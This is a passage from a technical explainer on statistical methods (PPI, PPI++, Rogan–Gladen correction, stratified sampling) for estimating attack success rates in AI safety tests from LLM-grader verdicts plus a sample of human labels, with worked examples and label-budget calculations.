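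In Said and Sani's study, the grader is useful under either version of PPI because most of the responses were harmful and most flags were correct. If their 270 labels were a random sample, plain PPI gives 70.7% ± 5.0 points and PPI++ gives 71.0% ± about 4 points, compared with ± 5.4 for the human labels alone and ± 6.5 for Rogan–Gladen.

#### Simulations and real preferences

Chen and colleagues tested the methods on simulated data with 2,000 responses per study. They tried true rates from 10% to 90%, sensitivities and specificities of 60%, 70% and 80%, and human labels on 1%, 5% or 10% of the responses. They simulated each of the 243 combinations 1,000 times. The nominal 90% intervals from all the corrections contained the true rate about 90% of the time, or more often for Rogan–Gladen with few labels. Uncorrected intervals often missed the true rate.

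Chen and colleagues report that PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than plain PPI intervals in the settings where sensitivity and specificity were equal. The advantage depends on the true rate. With 200 labels and both error rates at 20%, their variance formulas imply intervals 38% narrower when 10% of responses are positive, but only 14% narrower when half are.

Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as PPI++ intervals when sensitivity and specificity were both 60%. Such a grader has a J of 0.2, so the correction multiplies every chance difference between F and f by five. None of the simulated graders had a J above 0.6. The difference in width should be much smaller for a good safety grader. In the invented test, where J is 0.8, the Rogan–Gladen interval is 1.6 times as wide as the PPI++ interval.

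For real data, the researchers used Chatbot Arena votes comparing answers by Claude Opus 4 with answers by one of three rivals, with 414 to 494 votes per pairing. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 predicted which answer people would prefer. In each of 1,000 trials, the researchers kept the human votes for a random 10% of comparisons and hid the rest. The average full widths of the 90% intervals were as follows.

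| Method | Average width (points) |
| --- | --- |
| PPI++ | 27 to 30 |
| Plain PPI | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 76 points wide is almost useless for estimating a win rate. The uncorrected intervals were worse because, for some pairings, they never contained the true win rate.

The comparison omits an important baseline, the interval from human labels alone. Each trial had only 41 to 49 human votes, and the true win rates were all close to 50%. By the textbook formula, those votes alone would give a 90% interval 23 to 26 percentage points wide, slightly narrower than the PPI++ interval. The two graders were weak, with an estimated J between 0.14 and 0.46, so no method could have gained much from them. The experiment is good evidence that PPI++ is the safest of the corrections, but it doesn't show that these graders saved any human labelling.

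### What the wider interval buys

One argument for Rogan–Gladen is that it doesn't need a random sample of the test it corrects. A tester who believes that the grader's error rates stay the same across models can reuse one labelled sample, whereas PPI and PPI++ need new labels for each new model.

Suppose the developer in the invented test releases a safer version of the model, with a true ASR of 1%. The grader's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed, so it now flags 10.8% of responses. If the tester reuses the 400 old labels, plain PPI subtracts the old error of 8 points and gives 2.8%. PPI++ gives 6.6%, because it still treats about half of the flagged responses as harmful, when only 8% are. Rogan–Gladen gives (10.8 − 10)/0.8 = 1.0%, which is correct.

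So the most precise method on the old model is the most biased on the new one. But Rogan–Gladen's estimate has an interval of about ± 3.9 points, so the tester can say only that the new ASR is probably below 5%. Labelling 400 of the new responses would narrow the interval to roughly ± 1 point, whether or not the tester also uses the grader. Reusing old labels makes most sense when new ones are very expensive, or when a tester wants a quick check that a model hasn't become much worse.

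The choice therefore depends on which assumption the tester can defend. A tester can guarantee random selection by drawing the sample properly, but has to assume that the grader's error rates will stay the same on responses nobody has checked. Chen and colleagues leave shifts between the labelled and graded responses to future work. The lay summary of the conference version of *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* says only that calibrating the grader's outputs on human labels is "often, though not always" more reliable for the same labelling budget.

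### Scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts

Many graders give a score, such as the StrongREJECT grader's rating from 0 to 1. Turning the score into a verdict at some cut-off discards information, because a response just above the cut-off is less likely to be harmful than one far above it. Testers can keep that information by fitting a regression, which here means a rule that predicts the human label from the score:

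1. Use the labelled sample to estimate the chance that a response with a given score is harmful.
2. Average those predicted chances over all the responses.
3. Add the average difference between the human labels and the predictions in the labelled sample, which corrects for a badly fitting rule.

When there are only two possible scores, this is the same calculation as the one for flagged and unflagged responses. Suppose instead that the hypothetical grader had scored the same 10,000 responses from 1 to 4, with scores of 3 and 4 counting as flags.

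| Score | Responses | Harmful | Harmful share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 800 | 720 | 90% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 180 | 18% |
| 2 | 1,200 | 84 | 7% |
| 1 | 7,000 | 16 | 0.2% |

The verdicts alone gave an interval of ± 2.3 points from 400 labels. Applying PPI++ to the scores narrows it to ± 2.1 points. PPI++ can only fit a straight line between the score and the harmful share, but the share changes far more between scores 3 and 4 than between other neighboring scores. Estimating the harmful share separately at each score narrows the interval to ± 1.8 points.

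Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation with ratings from 1 to 3, where people's scores could take any value. The average human score was 1 for responses rated 1 and 2 for responses rated 2. For responses rated 3, they varied the average from 3 to 9. At 3, the relationship was a straight line and all the corrected intervals were equally wide. As the average rose, all the methods' intervals still contained the true average about as often as they should, but plain PPI had the widest intervals, followed by PPI++. Smooth curves and separate averages for each rating gave the narrowest intervals.

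A flexible rule can also fit chance patterns in a small labelled sample, making its predictions agree with those labels better than they would with new ones. This is another form of double-dipping. Song and colleagues describe a standard remedy called cross-fitting. The tester splits the labelled sample into several parts and predicts the labels in each part using a rule fitted only to the others, so that no response helps to predict its own label.

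## How many labels a corrected success rate needs

Estimating an attack success rate (ASR) of 10% to within 2 percentage points takes about 864 human labels if the tester ignores the grader. With the grader from the invented test and a very large graded set, PPI++ needs 527. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs 1,351, which is more than the tester would need without a grader.

### Labels for a given interval width

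When the graded set is very large, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the labelled sample. Each method's variance is then a constant V divided by the number of labels. For a 95% interval that extends d on either side of the estimate,

labels = V × (1.96/d)²

For ±2 points, d is 0.02 and the multiplier is 9,604. The table's last column shows how many labels the same interval requires with 10,000 graded responses instead of an unlimited number.

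| Method | Formula for V | V | Labels, unlimited verdicts | Labels, 10,000 verdicts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human labels alone | ASR × (1 − ASR) | 0.0900 | 864 | 864 |
| PPI++ | ASR × (1 − ASR) × (1 − ρ²) | 0.0549 | 527 | 545 |
| Plain PPI | D − (f − H)² | 0.0936 | 899 | 1,047 |
| Rogan–Gladen | [ASR × Se(1 − Se) + (1 − ASR) × Sp(1 − Sp)] / J² | 0.1406 | 1,351 | 1,735 |

With only 10,000 verdicts, the flagged rate has its own sampling error. PPI++ weights the verdicts by about a half, so this error barely affects its estimate. Plain PPI and Rogan–Gladen weight them by 1 or more, so they need many more labels to compensate.

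Halving the width of the interval quadruples the number of labels needed. An interval of ±1 percentage point requires about 3,460 labels using human labels alone and about 2,110 using PPI++, again assuming unlimited grader verdicts.

The tester has to guess the ASR before the test. For human labels alone, V increases with the ASR up to 50%, so a cautious tester plans for the highest plausible ASR. Planning for 20% instead of 10% raises the number of labels needed from 864 to 1,537. An interval of ±2 points is of little use for a very safe model. If the true ASR is about 1%, a tester might want ±0.5 points, which requires 1,521 labels.

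PPI++ also requires a guess at ρ², the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) comes with an R package, pppower, for planning studies of this kind.

### The case for counting human labels alone

A tester can have people label a random sample of responses and report the share they mark as harmful. This estimate is unbiased and its Clopper–Pearson interval keeps its stated coverage at any sample size. The tester doesn't have to estimate a weight. The tester can also use the labels to improve the grader's prompt, because the estimate doesn't depend on the grader.

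Chen and colleagues make the usual objection that an estimate from the labelled sample alone is too variable. In the invented test, making up for that extra variance takes 337 more labels, or about 28 hours of work if an expert spends five minutes on each response.

The cost is much smaller for safer models. The largest share of labels that PPI++ can save is ρ², which for a yes-or-no grader is

ρ² = J² × ASR × (1 − ASR) / [F × (1 − F)]

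where F is the flagged rate. The next table applies this to the graders compared earlier, assuming that each one's measured error rates hold at every ASR.

| Grader | Labels saved at ASR 1% | At ASR 10% | At ASR 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 7% | 39% | 64% |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 18% | 56% | 58% |
| Maple and colleagues | 1% | 8% | 22% |

For a model with an ASR of 1%, the invented grader would reduce the number of labels needed for ±0.5 points from 1,521 to 1,421. Many testers would reasonably label the extra 100 responses and report a simple count instead.

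The case for using the grader's verdicts is weaker at higher rates, but saving 39% or 56% of expert labels is still worthwhile. Most testers have already run the grader on every response, so using its verdicts takes only some extra analysis. Arawjo advises combining human and machine grading only when the full set is too large or costly to label by hand, as a safety test with 10,000 responses usually is.

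Lee and colleagues point out that an estimate still has variance even when people have labelled every response in the test. This is because the prompts are only a sample of those the tester could have used. For 10,000 responses at an ASR of 10%, that leaves an interval of about ±0.6 percentage points.

### Why more verdicts stop helping

Kim starts from the number of labels that a study would need without a grader, n*, and asks how many it needs when a language model has rated all N responses. Setting the two variances equal gives

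labels = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N)

As N grows, ρ²/N approaches zero and the number of labels needed falls towards n* × (1 − ρ²). More verdicts can't bring it below that limit, because they don't reduce the variation within the flagged and unflagged groups.

Kim gives the example of a study that would need 200 human ratings if it used no machine ratings. If the squared correlation between human and machine ratings is 0.70, the study needs 92 human ratings when it has 400 machine ratings, 65 when it has 2,000, and 60 when it has an unlimited number.

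The invented test shows the same diminishing returns. To estimate the success rate to within ±2 points, PPI++ needs about 634 labels when the test has 2,000 responses, 545 when it has 10,000 and 529 when it has 100,000. Once the grader has judged a few thousand responses, improving it helps more than grading more responses.

Kim warns that a pilot study can overestimate ρ², which makes the interval wider than planned. If a tester planned for a ρ² of 0.70 and collected 65 labels, but the true value was 0.39, those labels would give the same precision as about 104 human-only labels, not 200.

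Small pilots make this kind of mistake likely. Suppose people label 50 responses from the invented test and find 5 harmful ones, and the grader flagged 9 of the 50. If it flagged all 5 harmful responses, the estimate of ρ² is 0.51. If it missed one, the estimate is 0.29. Both results are ordinary for this grader, but to reach ±2 points, one would plan for 427 labels with the first estimate and 614 with the second. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value of ρ², or calculating the number of labels for a range of plausible values.

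### Can a grader save more than half the labels?

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proved that any unbiased estimate from a random labelled sample and the grader's yes-or-no verdicts needs at least as many labels as Kim's floor. The verdicts can therefore reduce the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most a factor of 1/(1 − ρ²).

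Their main theorem says that this multiplier is at most two, so the grader saves at most half the labels, if

50% ≤ agreement ≤ the evaluated model's score

The score is whatever the test measures, such as the share of questions a model answers correctly. The theorem is meant for new models that are better at a task than the model grading them. For example, on a yes-or-no question, a grader that is right 80% of the time can't reduce the number of labels needed by more than half when it grades a model that is right 90% of the time.

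Dorner and colleagues include safety tests in their framework by making the score the share of safe responses. The cap then applies if the grader makes errors at least as often as attacks succeed. For example, with an ASR of 10%, the score is 90%, so the cap applies if the grader agrees with people on 90% of responses or fewer.

This condition holds exactly when the grader's precision is 50% or lower. The grader's errors are its misses plus its false alarms, and the harmful responses are its misses plus its correct flags. Errors are therefore at least as common as harmful responses exactly when false alarms are at least as common as correct flags. For any grader that does better than chance, ρ² is at most precision times sensitivity, so a grader with a precision of 50% or lower can't have a ρ² above 0.5.

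The assumption often fits harm grading, though for a different reason from the one that motivated the theorem. Recognising harmful help is a different task from refusing to give it, and when harmful responses are rare, a few false alarms are enough to give a grader low precision, even if it is no less capable than the evaluated model. At an ASR of 1%, the leaderboard's grader would have a precision of about 25%, so the cap applies, and the actual saving of 18% is far below half.

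At an ASR of 10%, the same grader's precision would be 79%, the cap would no longer apply, and the grader could save 56% of the labels. Dorner and colleagues also prove a looser limit for better graders. If a grader makes ε times as many errors as the evaluated model, with ε below 1, the multiplier is at most 2/ε. When 10% of responses are harmful, the leaderboard's grader would err on 4.4% of all responses, so ε would be 0.44 and the multiplier could be at most 4.5, though its actual value is 2.3.

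Their experiments saved fewer labels than the theorem allows. They used language models to grade other models' answers on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and GPT-4 to grade conversations on MT-Bench, where experts had chosen the better of two answers. The multiplier stayed below two, and often far below on MMLU, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its verdicts consistently helped, but the multiplier was still below two when Llama 3.1 405B graded the stronger Claude 3.5.

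All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither test measured harm. Current graders probably make fewer errors, but developers have also reduced the ASRs those graders measure. The formula for ρ² is a better guide to the possible saving than the results on either benchmark.

Dorner and colleagues show that a grader can have any level of agreement with people from 50% to just under 100%, report the correct rate of harmful responses on average, and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. For example, if 1% of responses are harmful and the grader flags 1% of responses at random, it agrees with people 98% of the time, but its verdicts carry no information about which responses are harmful.

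### When there are only a few dozen labels

All of these savings assume that the tester knows the best weight for PPI++, but a few dozen labels may be too few to estimate it.

If a tester labels 20 random responses from the invented test, there is a 12% chance that none is harmful. In that case, the estimated covariance between verdicts and labels is zero, so the weight is zero, and PPI++ gives an ASR of 0% with an interval of zero width. A tester using only the human labels would also estimate 0%, but the Clopper–Pearson interval would extend to 17%.

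In *Regression for the Mean*, Eyre and Madras (2024) tested PPI++ with few labels on a task close to safety grading. They had more than 50,000 prompts with answers from several language models, and people had marked which answers were refusals. They ran 350 trials for each labelled sample size. In each trial, they drew 1,000 machine-graded answers and a small labelled sample, estimated the refusal rate, and compared it with the rate in the full dataset.

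PPI++ gave more accurate estimates than human labels alone across all the models pooled together. For individual models, it reduced the average error by about 30% in some cases and increased it by as much as 20% in others.

Eyre and Madras trace the failures to the formula for the weight, which divides the covariance by the variance of the grader's verdicts, F(1 − F). When the grader flags few responses, that variance is small, and dividing by it magnifies any error in the covariance. In the two examples they compare, the variance was twice as large where PPI++ succeeded as where it failed. The same problem should affect tests of well-defended models, because a good grader flags few of their responses.

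They propose two remedies:

- Ridge-PPI adds a positive number to the variance before dividing, which pulls the weight towards zero.
- Sigmoid-PPI replaces the straight line that predicts human labels from grader scores with an S-shaped curve, which suits yes-or-no labels better.

Ridge-PPI and Sigmoid-PPI both use cross-validation to decide how strongly to restrain the fit, fitting on part of the labelled sample and checking the predictions on the rest. Where PPI++ had done worse than human labels alone, both methods did about 10% better than those labels. The gains were largest at around 20 labels. With more labels, Ridge-PPI gave nearly the same results as PPI++, while Sigmoid-PPI needed an adjustment to keep its error from growing as the labelled sample approached the size of the graded set.

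Reducing the weight is a precaution with little downside. In the invented test, adding 0.05 to the variance of 0.1476 lowers the best weight from 0.49 to 0.36. Even with unlimited labels, using the lower weight would increase the corrected rate's variance by only about 4%.

#### The break-even number of labels

Kim writes that a language model reduces the number of human reviews needed even when it predicts their results only modestly well. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this fails for small samples. The paper derives the exact variance of PPI++ for any number of labels, assuming an unlimited graded set. Estimating the weight given to the grader's verdicts adds variance, and if the verdicts correlate too weakly with the human labels, this added variance is larger than the reduction from using the verdicts.

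A cross-fitted version of PPI++ uses each half of the labels to set the weight for the other half. If the grader's verdicts are unrelated to the human labels, this multiplies the variance by 1 + 2/(m − 2), where m is the number of labels. The increase is 11% with 20 labels and 2% with 100.

For normally distributed data, the verdicts help only if the correlation is above 1/√(m/2 − 2), which Mani and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb. For the invented grader, this rule implies that PPI++ starts to help at about 9 labels when the ASR is 10% and about 34 when it is 1%.

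Grader errors matter much more when labels are yes-or-no and few responses are harmful. Putting the invented grader's error rates into the exact formula gives the following changes in variance, compared with using human labels alone.

| Human labels | True ASR 10% | True ASR 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +7% | +72% |
| 30 | −9% | +45% |
| 50 | −21% | +25% |
| 100 | −30% | +9% |
| 400 | −37% | −3% |
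| Unlimited | −39% | −7% |

The break-even point is 24 labels at an ASR of 10% and about 236 at 1%. At both points, the labelled sample contains between two and three harmful responses on average. With fewer harmful responses, a single one that the grader happened to flag can push the weight far too high.

Using all the labels both to choose the weight and to estimate the ASR avoids splitting the sample, and in Mani and colleagues' experiments it tended to give smaller errors than cross-fitting. But the estimate is slightly biased, and the usual interval is too narrow. The method chooses the weight that minimizes the estimated variance, then calculates the interval as if that weight had been fixed in advance. The interval is therefore always narrower than the one from human labels alone, even when the estimate is less accurate. On a protein dataset with a correlation of 0.81, intervals from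 20 labels contained the true average only 87% of the time, while cross-fitted intervals were wider and contained it more often.

#### Rules of thumb

Arawjo used findings like these to set limits for a software package, evalstats. It reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels, and Arawjo recommends at least 30 for each condition in an experiment. The 15-label minimum is based partly on Eyre and Madras's results and partly on simulations, in which it was hardest to limit false findings and still detect real differences at about 15 labels.

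Based on simulations with 1,000 graded items, Arawjo also recommends aiming for a squared correlation of at least 0.4 and not using the grader below about 0.2. At 0.4, adding the grader was equivalent to having about 1.57 times as many human labels on average, and at least 1.36 times as many in every setting tested. At 0.2, the gain in the worst setting was only 6%. A tester with a grader below about 0.2 can analyse the human labels alone, or improve the grader and check it again on different labels.

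The invented grader almost meets this standard at an ASR of 10%, where its squared correlation is 0.39. At an ASR of 1%, neither it nor the leaderboard's grader reaches 0.2. The minimum of 30 labels is also far too low for a very safe model, because at an ASR of 1%, a random sample of 30 responses has a 74% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Perfect agreement between the grader and the human labels also needs care, because PPI then calculates the interval as if the grader made no errors. Suppose a grader matches all 30 human labels and flags 10% of a graded set of 10,000. Plain PPI gives an interval of about ±0.6 points, although 30 matches can't rule out an error rate of 9%. Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary responses to the labelled sample, one false alarm and one miss. The estimated bias stays at zero, but the interval widens to a much more realistic ±8.7 points.

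### Adding prior knowledge about the grader

Kim's floor applies when the tester learns about the grader's errors only from the labelled sample. A tester who already knew the error rates could get a much narrower interval. In the invented test, PPI++ gives an interval of ±2.3 points from 400 labels and 10,000 verdicts. If the tester also knew that sensitivity and specificity were exactly 90%, the narrowest interval would be ±0.9 points, and it would keep shrinking as the grader scored more responses.

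A tester won't know the grader's error rates exactly but may have a reasonable idea of them from earlier validations. Bayesian methods express this knowledge as a prior distribution, which gives the plausibility of each possible error rate before the new labels arrive, and then use the labels to update it. Suppose the prior for specificity is equivalent to 100 earlier labels on harmless responses, 90 of which the grader correctly passed. If 40 new labels include 36 harmless responses, and the grader passed 32 of them and flagged 4, the estimate becomes 122 out of 136. Its standard error is 2.6 percentage points, about half what the new labels alone would give.

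*Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (2024) adds this kind of prior information to PPI. Song and colleagues describe a close parallel in survey research, where statisticians fit a model to the people they sampled, predict everyone else's answers, and include the uncertainty of those predictions in the final estimate.

#### Keeping the error rates within bounds

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) instead restricts its estimates of the grader's sensitivity and false alarm rate to chosen ranges. It estimates both rates and the ASR together by maximum likelihood, using the four counts in the labelled sample and the numbers of flagged and unflagged responses in the graded set.

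The ranges can come from outside knowledge, but in their experiments Shen and colleagues calculated them from the labelled sample. Each range was a 75% credible interval for an error rate, starting from a prior that treats every rate as equally likely. The intervals narrow as labels accumulate. They stop the method from attributing a chance difference between the labelled sample and the graded set to an implausible change in the grader's error rates.

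The gains were modest in two tests. One estimated how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe responses on the SafeRLHF dataset, with Llama 3.3 70B as the grader. The other estimated how often a small language model misclassified online comments from Jigsaw, a dataset labelled for toxicity, with Llama 3.1 8B as the grader. In both tests, the limits reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with methods such as PPI++, which is like having 110 labels instead of 100. Combining the limits with groups based on the grader's confidence reduced the error by up to 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF.

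The ranges came from labels the method was already using, so these experiments show the value of constraining a noisy estimate but don't show how much outside knowledge would add. Shen and colleagues' theory also covers only fixed values for the error rates, not ranges estimated from the same labels.

#### What assumed bounds imply

A tester with no human labels could still assume bounds on the grader's sensitivity and specificity. Suppose the grader flags 18% of responses, and the tester is confident that the grader's specificity is between 0.85 and 0.95 and its sensitivity between 0.80 and 1. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives the ASR at the ends of these ranges.

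| Specificity | Sensitivity | Implied ASR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 3.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.80 | 4.6% |
| 0.95 | 1.00 | 13.7% |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 17.3% |

The ASR could therefore be anywhere from 3.5% to 17.3%. With 10,000 graded responses, sampling error in the flagged rate widens the range to about 2.6% to 18.4%. Grading more responses removes only this extra width. Human labels on about 73 randomly chosen responses would give an interval as wide as the original range, without any assumptions about the grader.

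Most of the range comes from uncertainty about specificity, as expected when the ASR is low. If the tester knew that specificity was 0.90, the same uncertainty about sensitivity would leave the ASR between 8.9% and 11.4%.

Shen and colleagues show that a mistake in the assumed false alarm rate also biases the result more than an equal mistake in the assumed sensitivity, by a factor of (1 − ASR)/ASR, which is nine at an ASR of 10%. More data doesn't remove this bias. In the invented test, with 400 labels and 10,000 verdicts, assuming a false alarm rate about 1.1 points too high or too low would cancel the advantage over PPI++. The assumed sensitivity would have to be wrong by almost 10 points to have the same effect.

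Even bounds that seem generous can exclude the true ASR. The leaderboard's grader had a specificity of 0.977 and a sensitivity of 0.764, both outside the ranges above. If it flagged 18% of responses, the true ASR would be 21.2%, which is above the upper bound. The bounds can also be too high. A grader with a specificity of 0.82 would flag 18% of responses from a model that never gave harmful help, but the bounds would put that model's ASR at 3.5% or more.

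The flagged rate cannot reveal the problem in either case, because 18% is consistent with the assumed bounds. A random sample of human labels can. If the model never gave harmful help, a sample of 400 responses would contain no harmful ones, and the upper Clopper–Pearson limit would be 0.9%, well below the supposed minimum of 3.5%. The tester should then discard the bounds and report the estimate from the human labels.

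## Which responses humans should label

In a simple random sample, most labels go to responses that the grader almost certainly got right. In the invented test, about 328 of 400 random labels fall on unflagged responses, and about 324 of those are harmless. If the tester instead labels 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses and weights the results by the size of each group, the 95% interval for the attack success rate (ASR) is ±1.8 points, compared with ±2.3 for PPI++ on a random sample. Using human labels alone, the tester would need to label about 1,065 random responses to match the ±1.8 interval.

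### Splitting labels between flagged and unflagged responses

Stratified sampling divides the responses into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. Let F be the flagged rate, P the grader's precision, and Q the share of unflagged responses that are harmful. The estimate is the one used earlier for counting the two groups separately:

ASR = F × P + (1 − F) × Q

With a labels on flagged responses and b on unflagged ones, its variance is

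F² × P(1 − P)/a + (1 − F)² × Q(1 − Q)/b

plus a small amount for sampling error in the graded set, which the intervals below include.

Neyman allocation minimizes this variance for a fixed number of labels by giving each stratum labels in proportion to its size times its standard deviation. In the invented test, half of the 1,800 flagged responses are harmful, so their standard deviation is 0.5, and 0.18 × 0.5 = 0.09. About 1.2% of the 8,200 unflagged responses are harmful, so their standard deviation is 0.11, and 0.82 × 0.11 is also about 0.09. Each stratum therefore gets 200 of the 400 labels.

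The even split is a consequence of this grader's equal sensitivity and specificity. Substituting error rates into the rule gives

flagged labels : unflagged labels = √(sensitivity × (1 − specificity)) : √((1 − sensitivity) × specificity)

The ASR cancels out, so the best split is the same for a dangerous model and a safe one. The next table applies the rule to the graders compared earlier, again assuming a true ASR of 10%, 400 labels, 10,000 graded responses and each grader's measured error rates.

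| Grader | Best share of labels on flagged responses | Random sample with PPI++ | Even split | Neyman allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invented example | 50% | ± 2.3 | ± 1.8 | ± 1.8 |
| *AI Security Leaderboard* | 22% | ± 2.0 | ± 2.1 | ± 1.9 |
| Maple and colleagues | 64% | ± 2.8 | ± 2.7 | ± 2.6 |

The leaderboard's grader raises few false alarms, so most of the uncertainty comes from its misses, and most of the labels should go to unflagged responses. For this grader, splitting the labels evenly between flagged and unflagged responses does slightly worse than labeling a random sample.

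A tester has to guess the error rates to choose the split, but a moderately wrong guess widens the margin of error only slightly. Splitting the invented test's 400 labels 300 to 100 gives ±2.1 points, whichever group gets the 300.

Labeling responses in proportion to stratum size (72 flagged and 328 unflagged) gives ±2.3 points, the same as PPI++ on a random sample. Stratifying by verdict therefore helps only because the tester can label a larger share of the flagged responses.

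### Balanced samples need weights

The even split would contain about 100 harmful responses among the 200 flagged ones and 2 or 3 among the 200 unflagged ones. Pooling the two halves gives an ASR of 25.6%. As in the curriculum-learning example, the tester has to weight each label by the number of responses it represents, which is 9 for a flagged response (1,800/200) and 41 for an unflagged one (8,200/200). This brings the estimate back to 10%.

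The other corrections also fail on unweighted balanced data. In the pooled sample, the grader's sensitivity appears to be 97.6% and its specificity 66.4%, although the true value of both is 90%. Putting those figures into the Rogan–Gladen formula gives an ASR of −24%, and plain PPI gives −6%. The tester can estimate precision without weighting, because the estimate uses only flagged responses.

### Rare misses among unflagged responses

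Some testers label only flagged responses, which shows how many flags are correct but not how many harmful responses the grader misses. If the tester used all 400 labels on flagged responses, they would learn that flagged harmful responses make up 9% of the test, to within about a percentage point. But the labels would be the same whether the grader misses nothing, which would make the true ASR 9%, or misses as many harmful responses as it catches, which would make it 18%.

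A tester who labels unflagged responses may still find no misses, as happens in about 9% of samples with the even split. The interval is then too narrow, because finding no misses among 200 labeled responses doesn't rule out misses in 1.5% of unflagged responses, which would add 1.2 points to the ASR.

The problem is worse for safer models, where Neyman allocation looks most attractive. With unlimited verdicts, the formula implies that the invented grader saves 64% of the labels a simple human count would need, whatever the ASR. PPI++ on a random sample saves only 7% when the ASR is 1%. At that ASR, labeling 200 flagged and 200 unflagged responses should give an interval of ±0.6 points, compared with ±0.9 for PPI++.

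However, the 8,920 unflagged responses would contain only 10 misses, and about 80% of samples of 200 would include none of them. Typically, the tester would find 17 harmful responses in the flagged sample and none in the unflagged sample. Using Clopper–Pearson bounds, with half of the 5% risk of error assigned to each group, the tester could conclude only that the ASR is below about 3.1%. With a simple random sample of 400 that included 4 harmful responses, the tester could conclude that it is below about 2.3%.

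The best way to choose responses for labelling depends on the claim being made. Neyman allocation minimises the typical error of the estimate, so it suits reporting an attack success rate. To certify that a very safe model's attack success rate is below a limit, a random sample can give a stronger result from the same number of labels.

### Splitting labels between harmful and harmless responses

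The Rogan–Gladen correction needs estimates of sensitivity and specificity, so a tester using it might want to choose how many harmful and harmless responses to label. Lee and colleagues derive a rule for this, assuming that the grader is nearly perfect:

harmless labels / harmful labels ≈ (1/flagged rate − 1) × √(false alarm rate / miss rate)

The paper simulated a grader with a 30% false alarm rate and a 10% miss rate. At a true ASR of 10%, the rule would assign 151 of 200 labels to harmless responses and 49 to harmful ones. The interval would then be about ±12 points, compared with about ±14 for an even split. The rule also gave shorter intervals than an even split in the paper's simulations.

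An even split is a weak baseline when most responses are harmless. In the invented test, the rule assigns 328 labels to harmless responses and 72 to harmful ones, which gives an interval of ±3.9 points. A random sample would contain about 360 harmless and 40 harmful responses, and would give ±3.8 points. The rule does slightly worse because it uses the flagged rate of 18% instead of the true ASR of 10%. With the true ASR, the best split for this grader is the same as the average split in a random sample.

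The gain is larger for a grader with very unequal error rates. For the leaderboard's grader, about 102 of the 400 labels are harmful under the rule, which narrows the interval from ±2.7 points to ±2.5. PPI++ on a random sample gives an even narrower interval of ±2.0 points.

The larger difficulty is that nobody knows which responses are harmful until people label them, whereas the grader's verdicts are available beforehand. Lee and colleagues' procedure starts with a pilot sample containing equal numbers of truly correct and truly incorrect responses, which correspond here to harmful and harmless ones. At an ASR of 10%, a tester would have to label about 1,020 random responses to find 102 harmful ones. Searching only the flagged responses would be quicker, but it would find only harmful responses that the grader had caught, so the grader's sensitivity would appear to be 100%. The rule is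 therefore most useful when a tester already has human-labelled responses, for example from an earlier study, and only has to choose which to run through a new grader.

### Strata based on topics and scores

A tester can also divide responses by topic and label more of them where the grader is less reliable. Kim works through an example with two groups of 500 responses each. The squared correlation between human and machine ratings is 0.8 in the first group and 0.3 in the second, and the goal is to match the precision that 200 human ratings would give without a grader. The design that needs the fewest human ratings uses 33 in the first group and 61 in the second, a total of 94. A poor split of 150 and 45 needs 195 for the same precision.

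That comparison overstates how much allocation usually helps. By Kim's formula, a single sampling rate for both strata would require about 101 ratings, so the best split needs only 7% fewer. Across the configurations Kim tried, the reduction reached 12.9% when the squared correlations were 0.8 and 0.1, but was barely 2% when they were 0.6 and 0.3.

In the invented test, splitting by verdict saves more, about 41% compared with PPI++ on a random sample when verdicts are unlimited. Kim assumes that human ratings vary equally in both strata, so the strata differ only in how well the grader predicts those ratings. Flagged and unflagged responses differ far more, because the standard deviation of the human labels is 0.5 in one group and 0.11 in the other.

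Scores allow finer strata. In the earlier example, the grader scored responses from 1 to 4. Labeling responses at random and estimating the harmful share separately for each score gave an interval of ±1.8 points. Neyman allocation would assign 106 of the 400 labels to score 1, 97 to score 2, 121 to score 3 and 76 to score 4, which narrows the interval to ±1.3 points. But only 16 of the 7,000 responses with a score of 1 are harmful, so a sample of 106 would usually contain none. That result would not rule out this group adding another 2 points to the ASR.

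#### Stratified prediction-powered inference

*Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) combines stratification with PPI++. The method applies PPI++ separately in each stratum, with a separate weight on the grader, and then averages the results in proportion to stratum size. It allocates labels to each stratum in proportion to the stratum's size times the standard deviation of the errors left after the correction. If the strata are a yes-or-no grader's verdicts, every response in a stratum has the same verdict, so PPI++ has no effect within a stratum and the method reduces to the stratified count above.

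The standard deviations are unknown before labelling, so Fisch and colleagues estimate them from the grader's confidence. If the grader gives a response a 90% chance of being positive, the estimated variance of that response's label is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Bad confidence scores can waste labels, but they don't bias the estimate, because the weights depend only on how many responses the tester drew from each stratum.

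The method was tested on three datasets, with ten strata based on the grader's scores. The figures below are the largest reported reductions in interval width compared with using human labels alone.

| Dataset | Quantity estimated | PPI++ | Stratified PPI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seahorse | Share of summaries supported by their source | 10% | 20% |
| AttributedQA | Share of answers supported by a linked document | 20% | 30% |
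| Galaxy | Share of galaxies that are spiral | 25% | 35% |

On Seahorse, stratified PPI with 300 human labels gave about the same precision as 600 human labels alone. In a simulation where the grader behaved identically in both strata, stratifying neither helped nor hurt. None of the datasets measured harmful responses, and the coverage guarantee holds only when each stratum has a large sample.

#### How much comes from the strata alone

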